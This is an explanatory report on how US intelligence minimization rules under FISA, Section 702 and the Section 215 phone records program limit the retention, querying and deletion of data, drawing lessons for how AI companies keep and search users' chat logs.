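# Lessons from intelligence minimization rules for retaining and searching AI usage logs

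## Minimization rules and the problem of AI usage logs

Minimization rules limit how an intelligence agency may collect, keep, search and share information about people who are not its targets. American agencies have worked under such rules since 1978. AI companies now face a similar question about their usage logs, which record what people type into an AI model, what the model answers and which account sent the request. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep these logs and scan them for people who are using the models to do harm.

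Intelligence agencies and AI companies share a basic difficulty in deciding what to keep. Nearly all their records concern people who have done nothing of interest, and nobody can tell at the start which few will matter later. An email to a businessman in Istanbul may become interesting only when his name turns up in a plot eighteen months later. A question about pesticide chemistry means nothing by itself, but it means more as the ninth in a series from one account. An organization that deletes everything immediately will never make those connections, but keeping everything forever creates a searchable record of millions of private lives, which somebody will eventually find a new use for.

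### The 1978 definition

The American rules grew out of a 1970s Senate inquiry, the Church Committee, which found that the executive branch had long been spying without warrants on people inside the United States because of their politics. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) lists those findings among the causes of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA. FISA required the government to show a special court, the FISA Court, probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Minimization rules covered the other people whose communications were collected along with the target's.

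Section 1801(h) of Title 50 of the US Code defines minimization procedures. The Attorney General must adopt procedures that "minimize the acquisition and retention, and prohibit the dissemination" of nonpublic information about US persons who have not consented, as far as the country's need for foreign intelligence allows. US persons are citizens, permanent residents and most American companies and associations. When an agency shares information that is not foreign intelligence, it may not name a US person unless the recipient needs the name to understand foreign intelligence. Despite both requirements, agencies may keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement purposes.

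The general definition doesn't specify a number of days or list permitted searches. It depends almost entirely on need, so the real limits are in the procedures that officials draft for each agency. The crime exception also means that a system built to find spies could, from the start, supply evidence against ordinary criminals. The rules themselves therefore allowed mission creep, the spread of data from one purpose to another.

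In 1978 Congress was thinking about wiretaps. If agents tapped an office switchboard to hear one employee, they could minimize by not listening when a colleague picked up the phone. Minimizing is much harder when a company hands over the contents of an entire email account.

### How Section 702 works

Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008, removed the requirement for a separate court order for each foreigner targeted abroad. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send the FISA Court a certification that lists the categories of intelligence they want, along with procedures for targeting, minimization and searching the data. If the court approves these, the government can for up to a year order US communications companies to hand over targets' messages. Congress let the law lapse in June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact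 of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force run until they expire.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) estimated 349,823 targets for 2025, up from 291,824 a year earlier, in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). When these targets exchange messages with Americans, the government collects the Americans' messages too. It calls this incidental collection and has never put a figure on it. In an official guide, *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the agencies concede that they have been "unable to devise an accurate, repeatable, and meaningful estimate". The FISA Court took the view that "large amounts of private U.S.-person information are likely to be acquired", in a 2024 opinion summarized by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Privacy advocates put the word "incidentally" in quotation marks,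 as in EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), with some reason, because everybody involved knows that these Americans' messages will be collected even though they are not the targets.

### What happens to one email

An accountant in Ohio might email a parts supplier in Istanbul about a late shipment without knowing that the supplier is a target of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

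The targeting rules apply at the moment of collection. Three NSA analysts have reviewed the proposal to target the supplier and concluded that he is a foreigner, outside the United States, and likely to communicate foreign intelligence. The law forbids them to target the accountant, or to target a foreigner in order to reach a particular person inside the country. Neither ban keeps her email from being collected, because the supplier really is the target and his provider hands over his mail, including her message.

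Her email is then stored as raw data, which means nobody has reviewed it yet. *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency* (2024) requires staff to label raw data and keep it only in authorized systems that only people with the right training can access. The NSA may also pass raw data to the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center when those agencies ask for a particular target's communications. Several copies of the email may therefore soon exist, under several sets of rules.

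The accountant's email can sit there unread until somebody runs a query. In *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certifications 2018*, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review, which hears appeals from the FISA Court, compared a query to an internet search. An analyst enters an address, a phone number or a phrase and gets back the stored messages that match. A search on the supplier's address would bring up the accountant's email along with the rest of his mail. A search on her own name is a US-person query, which is subject to stricter rules. *Querying Procedures Used by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2024) set a query standard with three parts. The agent must be looking for foreign intelligence, have "a specific factual basis" for expecting to find some, and frame the search so that it does not pull in other material unnecessarily. If the search term is the accountant's name, the agent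 must also write down that factual basis and get approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. An agent who only suspects her of cheating on her taxes may not run the search. The exceptions to that ban cover threats to life or serious injury, and the government's duties to produce or preserve evidence in litigation.

If an NSA analyst does open the email, the analyst must decide whether it contains foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. A note about a late shipment contains neither, so the analyst must destroy it "upon recognition". This protects the accountant less than it seems to, because the duty begins only when a person reads the email and sees that it is irrelevant. An email that no one opens stays in the system longer than one that an analyst reads and dismisses.

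If the email did contain something useful, the NSA could put it in a report, normally with her name masked by a phrase such as "named U.S. person #1". Officials at other agencies can ask for the name. In 2025, the NSA revealed 24,487 US-person identities in response to such requests, nearly twice the 2024 figure. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign hackers and critical infrastructure. The NSA can also send evidence of a crime to law enforcement with the name attached.

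Deletion is the last step. The retention limit for an email that nobody reviews is five years from the date the certification expires. A certification can last a year, so a message collected on its first day can be kept for six years. Encrypted messages can be kept for as long as codebreakers are working on them. A lawsuit can suspend the deadline, and a senior NSA official can extend it in writing for a whole category of communications.

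### What happens to one chat

A chemistry teacher planning a lesson on lab safety might ask an AI model which cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed.

AI companies have no equivalent of a targeting rule to limit what they collect. An intelligence agency intercepts messages meant for someone else, but an AI company is the intended recipient of its users' messages, and its model must receive them to answer. The company therefore collects every user's chats without suspecting anyone. Its first real choice is whether to store them. Some business customers have a zero data retention term in their contracts, so the company does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. For everyone else, the company's policy sets how long it keeps them, such as the 30 days that Anthropic applies to logs from its strongest models.

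The comparison gets awkward at the search stage. The accountant's email stays in storage until an analyst searches for it, but an AI company can have software read every chat as it comes in and flag the teacher's question within seconds. The FBI defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve stored data, and a program that scores every conversation for danger arguably doesn't do that. The NSA's definition, which is closer to the problem, treats sorting and labeling by machine as mere "processing", but not when a machine, with no human looking, "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation or prevention. Under that test, software that labels the teacher's chat is only processing it, but software that suspends her account has gone further.

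A flagged chat may then go to an employee, a contractor or a second AI model for review. The reviewer sees a lesson plan and closes the case. No surveillance statute requires the reviewer to destroy the chat at that point, so company policy and any applicable data protection law determine what happens to it and to the flag on the teacher's account. Sharing also depends on that policy and law, but the police or a party to a lawsuit can use legal process to demand the chat, and the company may choose to report a user it thinks is dangerous. There is no settled equivalent of masking. The company deletes the chat on the date set by its policy, unless it makes an exception for flagged material or a court orders it to preserve the log.

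### Four kinds of rule

Agencies and companies rely on four main kinds of rule: retention limits, query standards with written reasons, approval before a search, and audits afterward.

A retention limit is the only one of these rules that helps the accountant even if nobody ever opens her email. It requires no judgment from an analyst, but it deletes the records of guilty and innocent people alike, so a pattern that takes two years to emerge will never show up in a store that goes back 30 days. Exceptions can also leave a limit with little effect. The U.S. Code's *Procedures for the retention of incidentally acquired communications*, which Congress enacted in 2014, sets a separate five-year limit for communications collected without a court order or similar legal process. It has seven exceptions, one of which allows the head of an agency to keep communications longer by certifying to Congress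 that national security requires it.

Query standards influence the person running a search. Having to write down a reason may stop an idle or malicious search, because that person must think of a real justification or make one up. The written reason also gives a reviewer something to check later.

Prior approval requires a second person to agree to a search before it runs. At the FBI, who must approve depends on the risk. A supervisor can approve an ordinary search on a US person, but a lawyer must approve a search on a religious organization or a large batch of searches. The Deputy Director must approve searches on politicians, political groups or the news media, and no political appointee may take part in the decision. Because approval takes time, the FBI may skip it when a search could help avert a threat to life.

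Critics want the second person to be a judge. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that the FBI should need a warrant before it looks at Americans' communications in the Section 702 data. The government answers that a query only retrieves messages the agencies already hold lawfully. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the intrusion happens when the agency takes the message or when somebody reads it. The government's argument is stronger when AI companies make it, because their users sent them the chats, but it is still incomplete. A teacher who typed a question to get a reply did not obviously agree to have a company employee search her history a month later.

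Audits find bad searches after they happen and may deter some people who know that a check is coming, but only if the records are good enough. In 2018 the FBI proposed to log all its search terms without marking which ones related to Americans. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review rejected this, partly because the FBI could not then have given overseers a list of its US-person queries, or even a representative sample. The Justice Department now has to audit every FBI US-person query within 180 days, which is feasible because the FBI used only 7,413 US-person search terms in 2025. A company could have people check every search its own staff run, but not every automated scan of every chat.

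### What binds a company

FISA's minimization rules and the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, restrict the government but do not limit what an AI company does with its own logs. The company's contracts do bind it. A large business customer can negotiate over storage and access, while an ordinary user accepts the standard terms. The company also has a privacy policy, which it writes and can rewrite. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deception if it breaks a published promise, but that gives a company little reason to promise much.

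Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the firmest legal limits, and it protects people in the EU whatever their nationality. Its principle of purpose limitation requires a company to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. A company that keeps logs to catch misuse therefore can't automatically use them for advertising or to train its next model. The principle of storage limitation allows the company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Like the 1978 definition, these principles depend on need and don't specify a number of days. The company first decides how long is necessary, and it must be able to defend that decision.

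### Who checks, and what they can see

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the Section 702 procedures each year and can appoint outside lawyers to argue points that the government might not raise. It appointed two for the review that led to *In re DNI/AG 702(h) Certification 2025-A* (2025). If the court finds a defect, it can order the government to fix it within 30 days or stop the activity concerned. In February 2025 it found fault with procedures for a new certification aimed at drug trafficking. It thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the messages collected under the certification would not be foreign intelligence. But the court depends on the government to tell it how the rules are working, and it learns about improper searches mainly from the Justice Department's reports.

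An inspector general, the internal watchdog of an agency or department, can get much closer access to the data. The FBI's query standard does not apply to searches that support an inspector general's lawful oversight, so inspectors can examine the raw data and the search records themselves. They can publish what they find and recommend changes, but they cannot order an agency to stop.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent body within the executive branch that reviews counterterrorism programs. It works largely from documents. ODNI gave it the classified versions of a FISA Court opinion and of the underlying certifications and procedures (ODNI, 2025). This is far more than the public gets. The board can advise and criticize but cannot block a search.

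For an AI company, the nearest equivalent is a regulator, such as the data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR. On paper, these authorities have stronger powers than an inspector general: they can demand records, enter a company's premises, order it to stop using data, and fine it up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. But they don't routinely see the logs. A regulator usually arrives after a complaint, a data breach or a news story, and until then the company's staff may be the only people who know which chats they have opened.

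## How the NSA approved searches of phone records

From 2006 to 2015, with the FISA Court's approval, the NSA held records of most Americans' phone calls. The callers' main protection was a rule about how a search could begin. Phone companies sent the agency their new calling records every day, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found that the vast majority described calls between two people inside the United States. The program resembles an AI company's usage logs more closely than Section 702 does, because the agency stored everyone's records and applied safeguards only afterward.

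Each record gave the two phone numbers and the date, time and length of the call. The records did not include names or what was said, although the NSA could match a number to a name with a reverse directory. The Board did not find this very reassuring, since these details can reveal what a call was about, as with a forty-minute call to a suicide hotline.

President George W. Bush had started the collection in October 2001 on his own authority. In May 2006, the government asked the FISA Court to approve it under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an investigation. Government lawyers admitted that a substantial portion of the records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of them were relevant because tracing a terrorist's contacts requires a complete archive. An AI company can make a similar argument for keeping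 ordinary chats.

### How a search started

The court let the NSA keep the records for five years but did not let analysts browse them. Every search had to start from a particular phone number or similar identifier, known as the seed, and one of 22 designated NSA officials had to approve the seed first.

The official had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's order. The official needed facts, not just a hunch, but those facts could fall short of the probable cause required for a traditional FISA order. In the Board's example, one intelligence report indicates that a person has emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, and another gives a phone number that the person seems to use. Together, the reports justify a search on that number.

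The rules gave Americans some extra protection. The NSA presumed that any US number belonged to a US person unless it had contrary information. It could not approve such a number for searches solely because of activity protected by the First Amendment, such as attending a particular place of worship or buying a particular book, but officials could still count those activities alongside other evidence. Approval lasted six months for a US person's number and a year for anyone else's, and analysts could repeat the search during that time.

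The analyst then typed the seed into software designed to reject unapproved numbers. The software found the numbers that had been in contact with the seed, then the numbers in contact with those, and so on, which the NSA calls contact chaining. Each step is a "hop", and the limit was three hops.

Suppose the Istanbul supplier's number became a seed, and the accountant in Ohio had phoned him about the late shipment. She is one hop away, so the analyst can see every call she has made or received that is still in the archive. Her sister is two hops away, and the analyst can see all the sister's archived calls too. The sister's dentist is three hops away and appears in those call records. No official had to suspect the accountant, the sister or the dentist of anything.

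If the analyst found something useful, the NSA could report it to the FBI or another agency. Before any information about a US person left the NSA, one of five senior officials had to determine that it related to counterterrorism and that the recipient needed it to understand the rest of the information. Justice Department and NSA lawyers also reviewed a sample of the written justifications for seeds at least once every 90 days. The NSA's monthly reports to the court typically described only one example of a suspicion finding.

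### How far three hops reach

The Board estimated how many numbers a search could reach by assuming that each number has 75 contacts not already in the chain. The first hop adds 75 numbers, the second adds 75 × 75, and the third adds 75 × 75 × 75. The last column below shows the results multiplied by 300, because the NSA searched on slightly fewer than 300 seeds in 2012.

| Distance from the seed | Numbers added, one seed | Numbers added, 300 seeds |
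|---|---|---|
| One hop | 75 | 22,500 |
| Two hops | 5,625 | about 1.7 million |
| Three hops | 421,875 | about 127 million |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody has published a count of the people the real searches reached. The last column is probably too high for 75 contacts each, because it assumes that no two seeds share any contacts, and seeds from the same terrorist group would surely share some. Real callers also vary a lot in how many contacts they have. A pizzeria connects thousands of strangers, so NSA technicians could remove such high-volume numbers.

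Even if each number had 30 contacts rather than 75, a single seed would reach 27,000 numbers at the third hop. Dropping that hop would spare far more people than modestly tightening the suspicion standard, because the standard applied only to the seed. The government had asked for the third hop in 2006, although a similar program for internet records allowed only two. It reasoned that spam connects huge numbers of email accounts, while a telephone can't contact so many people at once.

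The five-year limit did not apply to search results. Analysts could keep them, combine them with other intelligence, and search them again using terms that nobody had approved. In late 2012 the court let the NSA automate its searches of the phone records. The NSA's system periodically ran three-hop chains from every approved seed and copied the results into a repository called the "corporate store". Analysts could search the store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose. The court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches, although other NSA rules may have.

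The Board calculated that the corporate store could have contained records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. The strict rule protected only the original archive, and much of that archive could end up in a second store with weaker rules. An AI company could easily repeat this mistake if it deletes ordinary chats after 30 days but keeps each flagged chat and everything linked to it. This retained material may eventually exceed what is in the main store.

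### The alert list

In January 2009 the government told the FISA Court that the NSA had been breaking the suspicion rule every day since the court first approved the program. The NSA kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Software compared new calling records with the list as they arrived and notified counterterrorism staff of any match. According to the FISA Court's *Order* (2009), officials had approved only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list on January 15, so the NSA should not have compared the other 89 percent with the records.

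The NSA did apply the rule at the next step, where analysts were supposed to build chains only from approved numbers. It explained the first step by saying that the court had restricted access to "archived data" and that some staff thought incoming records were not archived yet. The court replied that this reading "strains credulity". Under that reading, the NSA could decide when the rule applied, because it decided when and where to archive the records.

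When the NSA's computer found a match, staff learned that a number they were interested in had turned up in the calling records, which is what they would have learned by typing it in. The NSA's position is still somewhat understandable, because no person saw anything unless there was a match. The FBI later had its own dispute over whether its filtering tools ran queries. AI companies make this kind of comparison whenever they scan chats on arrival, so a rule that covers only the searches employees type leaves out most of a company's searching.

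The court had also been approving the system based on inaccurate descriptions of it. In August 2006 the NSA reported that its alert list contained 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the suspicion standard. An NSA lawyer had circulated the draft and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was "absolutely true". None of them corrected it, and the government gave a similar description in every later report through December 2008. The government acknowledged that the descriptions were inaccurate in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009). The NSA said that its technical staff and lawyers had meant different things by the same terms, and that no single person fully understood how the system worked. That excuse is believable, but it also means that the court could not have learned how the system worked by asking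 any one person.

Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. They did not realize that their search tool was reaching the phone records. The NSA retrained them and changed the tool so that analysts had to turn on access to the records and acknowledge that they were using it. One analyst who had not installed the new version searched on five more unapproved numbers. Two others then searched on 280 unapproved numbers, despite the new software and extra training. In February 2009, an internal review found a second automated tool that had been using unapproved numbers since May 2006.

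In an order dated March 2, 2009, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse attributes to Judge Walton, the court concluded that the minimization procedures had been violated so often that this part of the program had "never functioned effectively". Walton let the collection continue, partly because the government kept insisting that the records were vital to national security. But he barred analysts from using them unless the court approved each search. The government could skip prior approval only when there was an imminent threat to life, and it then had to inform the court by 5 p.m. on the next business day.

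Walton also wanted proof that the technical fixes worked and that the program was worth having. The government had cited 275 reports, which gave the FBI 2,549 phone numbers and led it to open three preliminary investigations. Walton did not think opening a preliminary investigation was particularly significant in itself. The court let the NSA resume approving its own seeds in September 2009, after the agency completed its review.

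The program was secret until *The Guardian* revealed it in June 2013, using documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden. The ACLU's *Order from the Foreign Intelligence Court* records that the government released Walton's order that September, more than four years after he issued it.

### The Board's verdict in 2014

The leak prompted a review by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which included classified briefings and a demonstration at the NSA. The board found no evidence of bad faith and no significant intentional misuse, and attributed the violations to the program's complexity and enormous scale. But it still considered the risk of mission creep and abuse serious, given how the government had used personal information in the twentieth century. The rules depended on the NSA continuing to behave well, and a less scrupulous agency would be strongly tempted to misuse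 the database.

The Board was more critical of the program's value. It could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might well have found anyway.

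When the records did help, they mostly supplied extra leads about people investigators already knew about, and the FBI could usually get those leads by other means. The records also helped show that some foreign plots had no connection to the United States. This is valuable because it stops investigators from wasting time in an emergency, but the Board doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's calling records.

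The majority also concluded that Section 215 had never authorized the program. If every phone record is relevant because the search method needs them all, the word "relevant" no longer excludes anything. The majority recommended ending the program, but two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed. Brand argued that the test could not simply be whether the program had already been the key to stopping an unknown attack. Her objection is fair, because such attacks are rare and seven years is a short time to judge by. But the Board also found no investigation of a threat to the country in which the program had made a concrete difference, which is a much easier test to meet.

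### Court approval and company-held records

President Obama announced changes on January 17, 2014, six days before the Board published its report. The NSA would follow contacts for two hops instead of three, and it would need the FISA Court to approve each seed except in an emergency. The court adopted both changes in February. It had already approved searches case by case in 2009, and a court can manage a few hundred seeds a year.

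The NSA still held the archive after these changes. Congress ended that arrangement with the USA FREEDOM Act of June 2015, and bulk collection stopped at the end of that November. Under the new law, the phone companies kept their own records, and the government had to persuade the court that there was a reasonable, articulable suspicion about a particular number before requesting any. The companies then handed over the first-hop records, and the NSA could send the numbers in them back to the companies to request the second-hop records.

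Existing federal regulations required companies to keep toll billing records for at least 18 months, and the law did not make them keep records for five years on the NSA's behalf. Investigators might therefore lose access to records of some older calls, but the NSA could no longer search the records of people with no link to an approved number, regardless of how its software worked. Proposals to leave AI logs with the customers who generated them are attractive for a similar reason.

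Congress created the program to end bulk collection, but the NSA still obtained about 534 million call records in 2017 under orders covering 40 targets, according to ODNI. That count includes duplicates, and two people who call each other over a long period can produce thousands of records, so the number of people involved was far smaller.

The new arrangement also introduced a weakness, because the NSA now depended on each company to answer its requests correctly. A mistake at the first hop could spread when the agency used the result to request the second. In June 2018 the NSA announced that its analysts had noticed technical irregularities in the data from phone companies, and that it had received some records it was not authorized to receive. Because it could not separate the good records from the bad, it had begun in May to delete every call record it had obtained under the program since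 2015.

The NSA deserves some credit because its analysts noticed the problem and the agency told the public within months, whereas the alert list stayed secret for years. But the agency also deleted everything it had lawfully collected, because nobody had built a way to trace a bad record back to the request that produced it. An AI company that links accounts automatically needs to be able to trace its records this way. If it wrongly connects an innocent user to a suspicious one, it can then find and undo everything that followed from that link without deleting all its records.

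The NSA received more improper records in October 2018 and shut the program down in early 2019. In February 2020 the Board reported that the program had cost about $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports. Only two had given the FBI information it did not already have. The FBI looked into the person named in one and took no further action, while the other led it to open an investigation. The program's legal authority lapsed the following month.

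## Deletion deadlines for NSA internet data

Like the phone records, messages collected under Section 702 have a five-year retention limit, but the limit has so many exceptions that two emails sent on the same day can have very different deletion dates.

Suppose the NSA collected the Ohio accountant's email on May 1, 2024. The certifications then in force were due to expire on April 4, 2025, and the five-year retention period starts on that date. The NSA's July 2024 procedures therefore require it to delete the email by April 4, 2030 if nobody reviews it, though other events would change that deadline.

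| What happens to the email | When the NSA must delete it |
|---|---|
| Nobody reviews it | April 4, 2030 |
| An analyst reads it in 2026 and finds nothing useful | Immediately, in 2026 |
| An analyst finds foreign intelligence that requires her name | No fixed date |
| It contains evidence of a crime, and the NSA gives it to federal law enforcement | No fixed date |
| It is encrypted, and codebreakers crack it on September 1, 2032 | September 1, 2037 |
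| A senior NSA official extends the limit for that category of messages | Whatever date the official sets |
| The Justice Department needs it for a lawsuit that outlasts April 2030 | Promptly after the department lifts the hold |

The foreign intelligence exception allows the NSA to keep a message involving an American indefinitely if its rules would let it name that person in a report. For instance, if a message discussed a supplier's sale of missile parts, the NSA might need the name of an American accountant involved to understand the deal.

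The rules are stricter if the supplier was also in Ohio when he received the email. The NSA must then destroy the email promptly, unless its director finds in writing that the supplier was a proper target and that this particular email meets one of four conditions, such as containing evidence of a crime. Even then, the NSA can normally hold the evidence for only six months while law enforcement decides whether it needs the original.

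For encrypted messages, the five-year limit starts only when the NSA decrypts them. The agency can't judge a message that it can't read, and a fixed deadline would force it to delete the messages that spies protect best. But people with nothing to hide also encrypt their email, and under this rule the NSA may keep it longer than unencrypted email.

The exception for lawsuits is better designed because it delays deletion without giving intelligence analysts more time to search. The Justice Department must identify the case and the material in writing, and normally only people working on the case can see messages that the NSA would otherwise have deleted.

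### Messages from the internet backbone

The NSA gets most Section 702 messages from internet companies such as email providers. It also intercepts traffic on the internet's backbone, the main lines that carry data between networks, which it calls upstream collection. In 2011, the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702. Only about 9 percent came from upstream collection, but it caused a disproportionate share of the legal problems.

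Part of the problem was "about" collection, in which the NSA's equipment picked up messages that mentioned a target's email address, even if the target had neither sent nor received them. If the accountant had sent the supplier's email address to her sister in Cleveland, and the network had routed that email through another country, the NSA could have collected it.

A single internet transaction can contain many messages, as when a webmail program loads an inbox. If one message mentioned a target, the NSA's equipment collected all of them.

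The government first told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about the bundles in May 2011. In the court's *Memorandum Opinion* that October, the judge complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection program. One of the earlier disclosures concerned the phone records program.

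The court wanted to know how many of these messages were wholly domestic, meaning that the sender and every recipient were in the United States. NSA staff checked by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the 13.25 million transactions that the agency had collected upstream in the first half of 2011. About 90 percent contained a single message. The other 5,081 were bundles of several messages, and ten of those included a wholly domestic message. From the sample, the court estimated that the NSA was collecting between 2,000 and 10,000 bundles a year that included a wholly domestic message.

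The court also concluded that the NSA was probably collecting tens of thousands more wholly domestic messages a year in single-message transactions. This figure is less certain, because the main review had not checked those transactions for domestic messages. The NSA would say only that such messages should be no more common there than in the bundles, so the court applied the bundle rate, about 0.2 percent, to roughly 11.9 million single messages. The result, about 23,000 in six months or 46,000 a year, is an upper limit based on ten observations. Even the lower figure for bundles was a serious problem, because the court had approved the program believing that the NSA's filters would prevent domestic collection except in "theoretically possible" cases.

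### Why the 2011 rules were deficient

The court accepted that the NSA could not yet filter out the unwanted messages, and that the bundles contained valuable intelligence the agency could not get any other way. The judge objected mainly to how the agency planned to handle the bundles after collecting them.

The government proposed a warning banner on analysts' screens. Before using a message from a bundle, an analyst would check whether it was to, from or about a target. The analyst could ignore the rest of the bundle unless one of the messages was obviously wholly domestic, in which case the NSA would delete the whole bundle. Otherwise the bundle would stay in the general store for at least five years, with no label to warn the next analyst.

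The court concluded that this approach "tends to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information about Americans. It found that the rules violated FISA and the Fourth Amendment. It also doubted that busy analysts would spot domestic messages, since NSA reviewers could not tell, even after intensive study, whether 224 of the 5,081 bundles contained any. The government conceded that labels would be better but had not worked out whether they were feasible.

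In November 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved revised rules. Software would identify the bundles and label them according to whose account they came from. If the account belonged to a non-target who was in the United States or whose location was unknown, the bundle went into a segregated store. Only specially trained analysts could open that store, and they could not move a bundle out until they had determined it contained no wholly domestic messages. Analysts also had to document their decisions so that auditors could check them.

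The deadline for deleting unreviewed bundles was shortened to two years after the certification expires. If the accountant's email had arrived in a bundle under that rule, the NSA would have had to delete it by April 4, 2027, three years earlier than in the table.

The revised rules also banned analysts from searching any upstream internet data with terms tied to known US persons. The NSA had built software to segregate the bundles but relied on analysts to remember the search ban.

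### The forbidden searches

Analysts kept running the searches anyway. The NSA's inspector general found violations in the first three months of 2015, and preliminary results from other reviews suggested the problem was widespread in every period they covered. The government has kept the number of searches secret.

The NSA mainly blamed human error, but the design of its tools made errors likely. Some tools searched several databases at once and included the upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. In its April 2017 opinion, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court observed that requiring analysts to opt in would have made compliance more likely. With an opt-in tool, an analyst who forgot about the ban would not have searched the upstream data by default.

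The court also criticized the government for not disclosing the problem sooner. The government did not mention the internal reviews at a hearing on October 4, 2016. It told the court about the problem on October 24, two days before the deadline for approving the next year's procedures. Judge Rosemary Collyer attributed the failure to mention the reviews to an institutional "lack of candor" at the NSA and called the searches "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". She put off the decision twice, but refused to give the government as much time as it wanted.

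The highest error rate in the opinion involves a different rule, which applied to other Section 702 data. Before searching that data for an American, analysts had to get approval based on facts showing that the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence. The NSA examined searches made with one tool from November 2015 to May 2016 and estimated that about 85 percent had broken the minimization rules.

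The 85 percent figure covers only searches for Americans whom the government was already targeting under other parts of FISA, not all NSA searches, and many of the improper searches repeated the same term with different dates. But the problem had existed since about 2012, and the court saw no reason to think that those six months were unusually bad. The NSA could not identify any intelligence reports that relied on the improper searches, because its reports cited the messages and not the searches that found them.

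ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* calls the upstream searches "inadvertent". Goitein (2026), a critic of the program, told Congress that agencies had broken the limits on Section 702 data "repeatedly, and in some cases systemically". Both descriptions fit these searches, because analysts can break a rule by mistake for years if their tools make the mistake easy, and their lack of bad intent does not help the people whose messages they read.

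### Ending "about" collection

To enforce the ban, the NSA retrained analysts and changed its most popular search tools, and the inspector general found far fewer bad searches in early 2016 than a year before. The agency could have kept the ban and tried harder to enforce it, but in mid-March 2017 it was still finishing a list of the systems that stored upstream data and the tools that could search it. It could not build the ban into a tool it had not yet identified, and another instruction to analysts would have had the same weakness as the first.

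On March 30, 2017, the government told the court that the NSA would stop "about" collection. The agency would take a bundle only when it could ensure that the target was a party to every message in it. ODNI says that the NSA decided this after evaluating the program and the available technology. The change also meant that analysts would not see most of the messages that had worried the court, even if they searched improperly.

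Narrowing the collection had a drawback, since the government had argued in 2011 that it could get some foreign intelligence only through the broader collection. The court also lifted the ban on searching upstream data for Americans, because the remaining messages no longer raised the same concerns. This removed a formal protection for Americans, though analysts had often ignored it. Such searches now needed the same approval and written statement of facts as searches of other Section 702 data.

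The NSA also agreed to lock away and destroy nearly all the raw upstream internet data it had acquired up to March 17, 2017, including messages to and from legitimate targets. It expected this to take up to a year. The NSA kept intelligence reports and completed transcripts based on the data, and backup copies remained until their normal deletion dates. The 2024 procedures still require staff to destroy any of these old transactions as soon as they find them, presumably in case some remain.

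Congress wrote the ban on "about" collection into law in January 2018. The U.S. government's *Ex Parte Submission of Reauthorization Certifications* (2018) explains that officials changed the procedures to match. The law bans only intentional collection, so the procedures also require the NSA to destroy any "about" messages it collects by accident and later recognizes.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court left the two-year limit in place in April 2017, but the NSA's 2024 procedures give upstream data acquired since March 18, 2017 the same five-year limit as other messages. In March 2025, the court reviewed the few changes to the next set of procedures, none of which affected the NSA's deadlines. A longer limit is easier to defend without "about" collection, but the NSA can again keep an American's unread message from the internet backbone for five years instead of two.

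### When the software fails

Software can fail too, and such failures may go unnoticed for longer. From April 2015 to January 2016, an error may have caused the NSA to label some bundles incorrectly and leave them out of the segregated store. The government first told the court that the error could have affected about 1.3 percent of upstream internet collection in that period, then corrected the figure to 3.7 percent. The NSA also never gave any analyst the training required to work with the store, so it presumably protected the Americans whose messages were inside but could not have produced much intelligence.

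Automatic deletion was also unreliable. In July 2015 the government reported that one NSA database had not been removing Section 702 records due for deletion. In early October it told the court that the NSA had now removed them, but later that month it admitted that a malfunction had left the removal incomplete. The NSA finished removing the records in February 2016. Two other systems had kept messages beyond the two-year and five-year limits. The CIA found similar faults in its own deletion software while investigating something else. MI5, the Dutch services and Europol have also had disputes over deletion.

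The court encouraged the government to test whether its automated systems were working as intended, which is good advice for an AI company that promises to delete chats after 30 days. The company could plant dummy chats in its logs and search for them on day 31, including in copies that staff made for other purposes. It could also leave ordinary chats out of staff search results by default, so that employees must choose to include them.

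## FBI searches of Section 702 data

Like the NSA's search tools, the FBI's had the flaw of including Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. In the year to November 2021, the FBI searched that data using almost three million terms tied to US persons. Three years later, the figure was 5,518. FISA Court opinions and the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describe the change in enough detail to show which rules helped, and they also describe searches that nobody counted.

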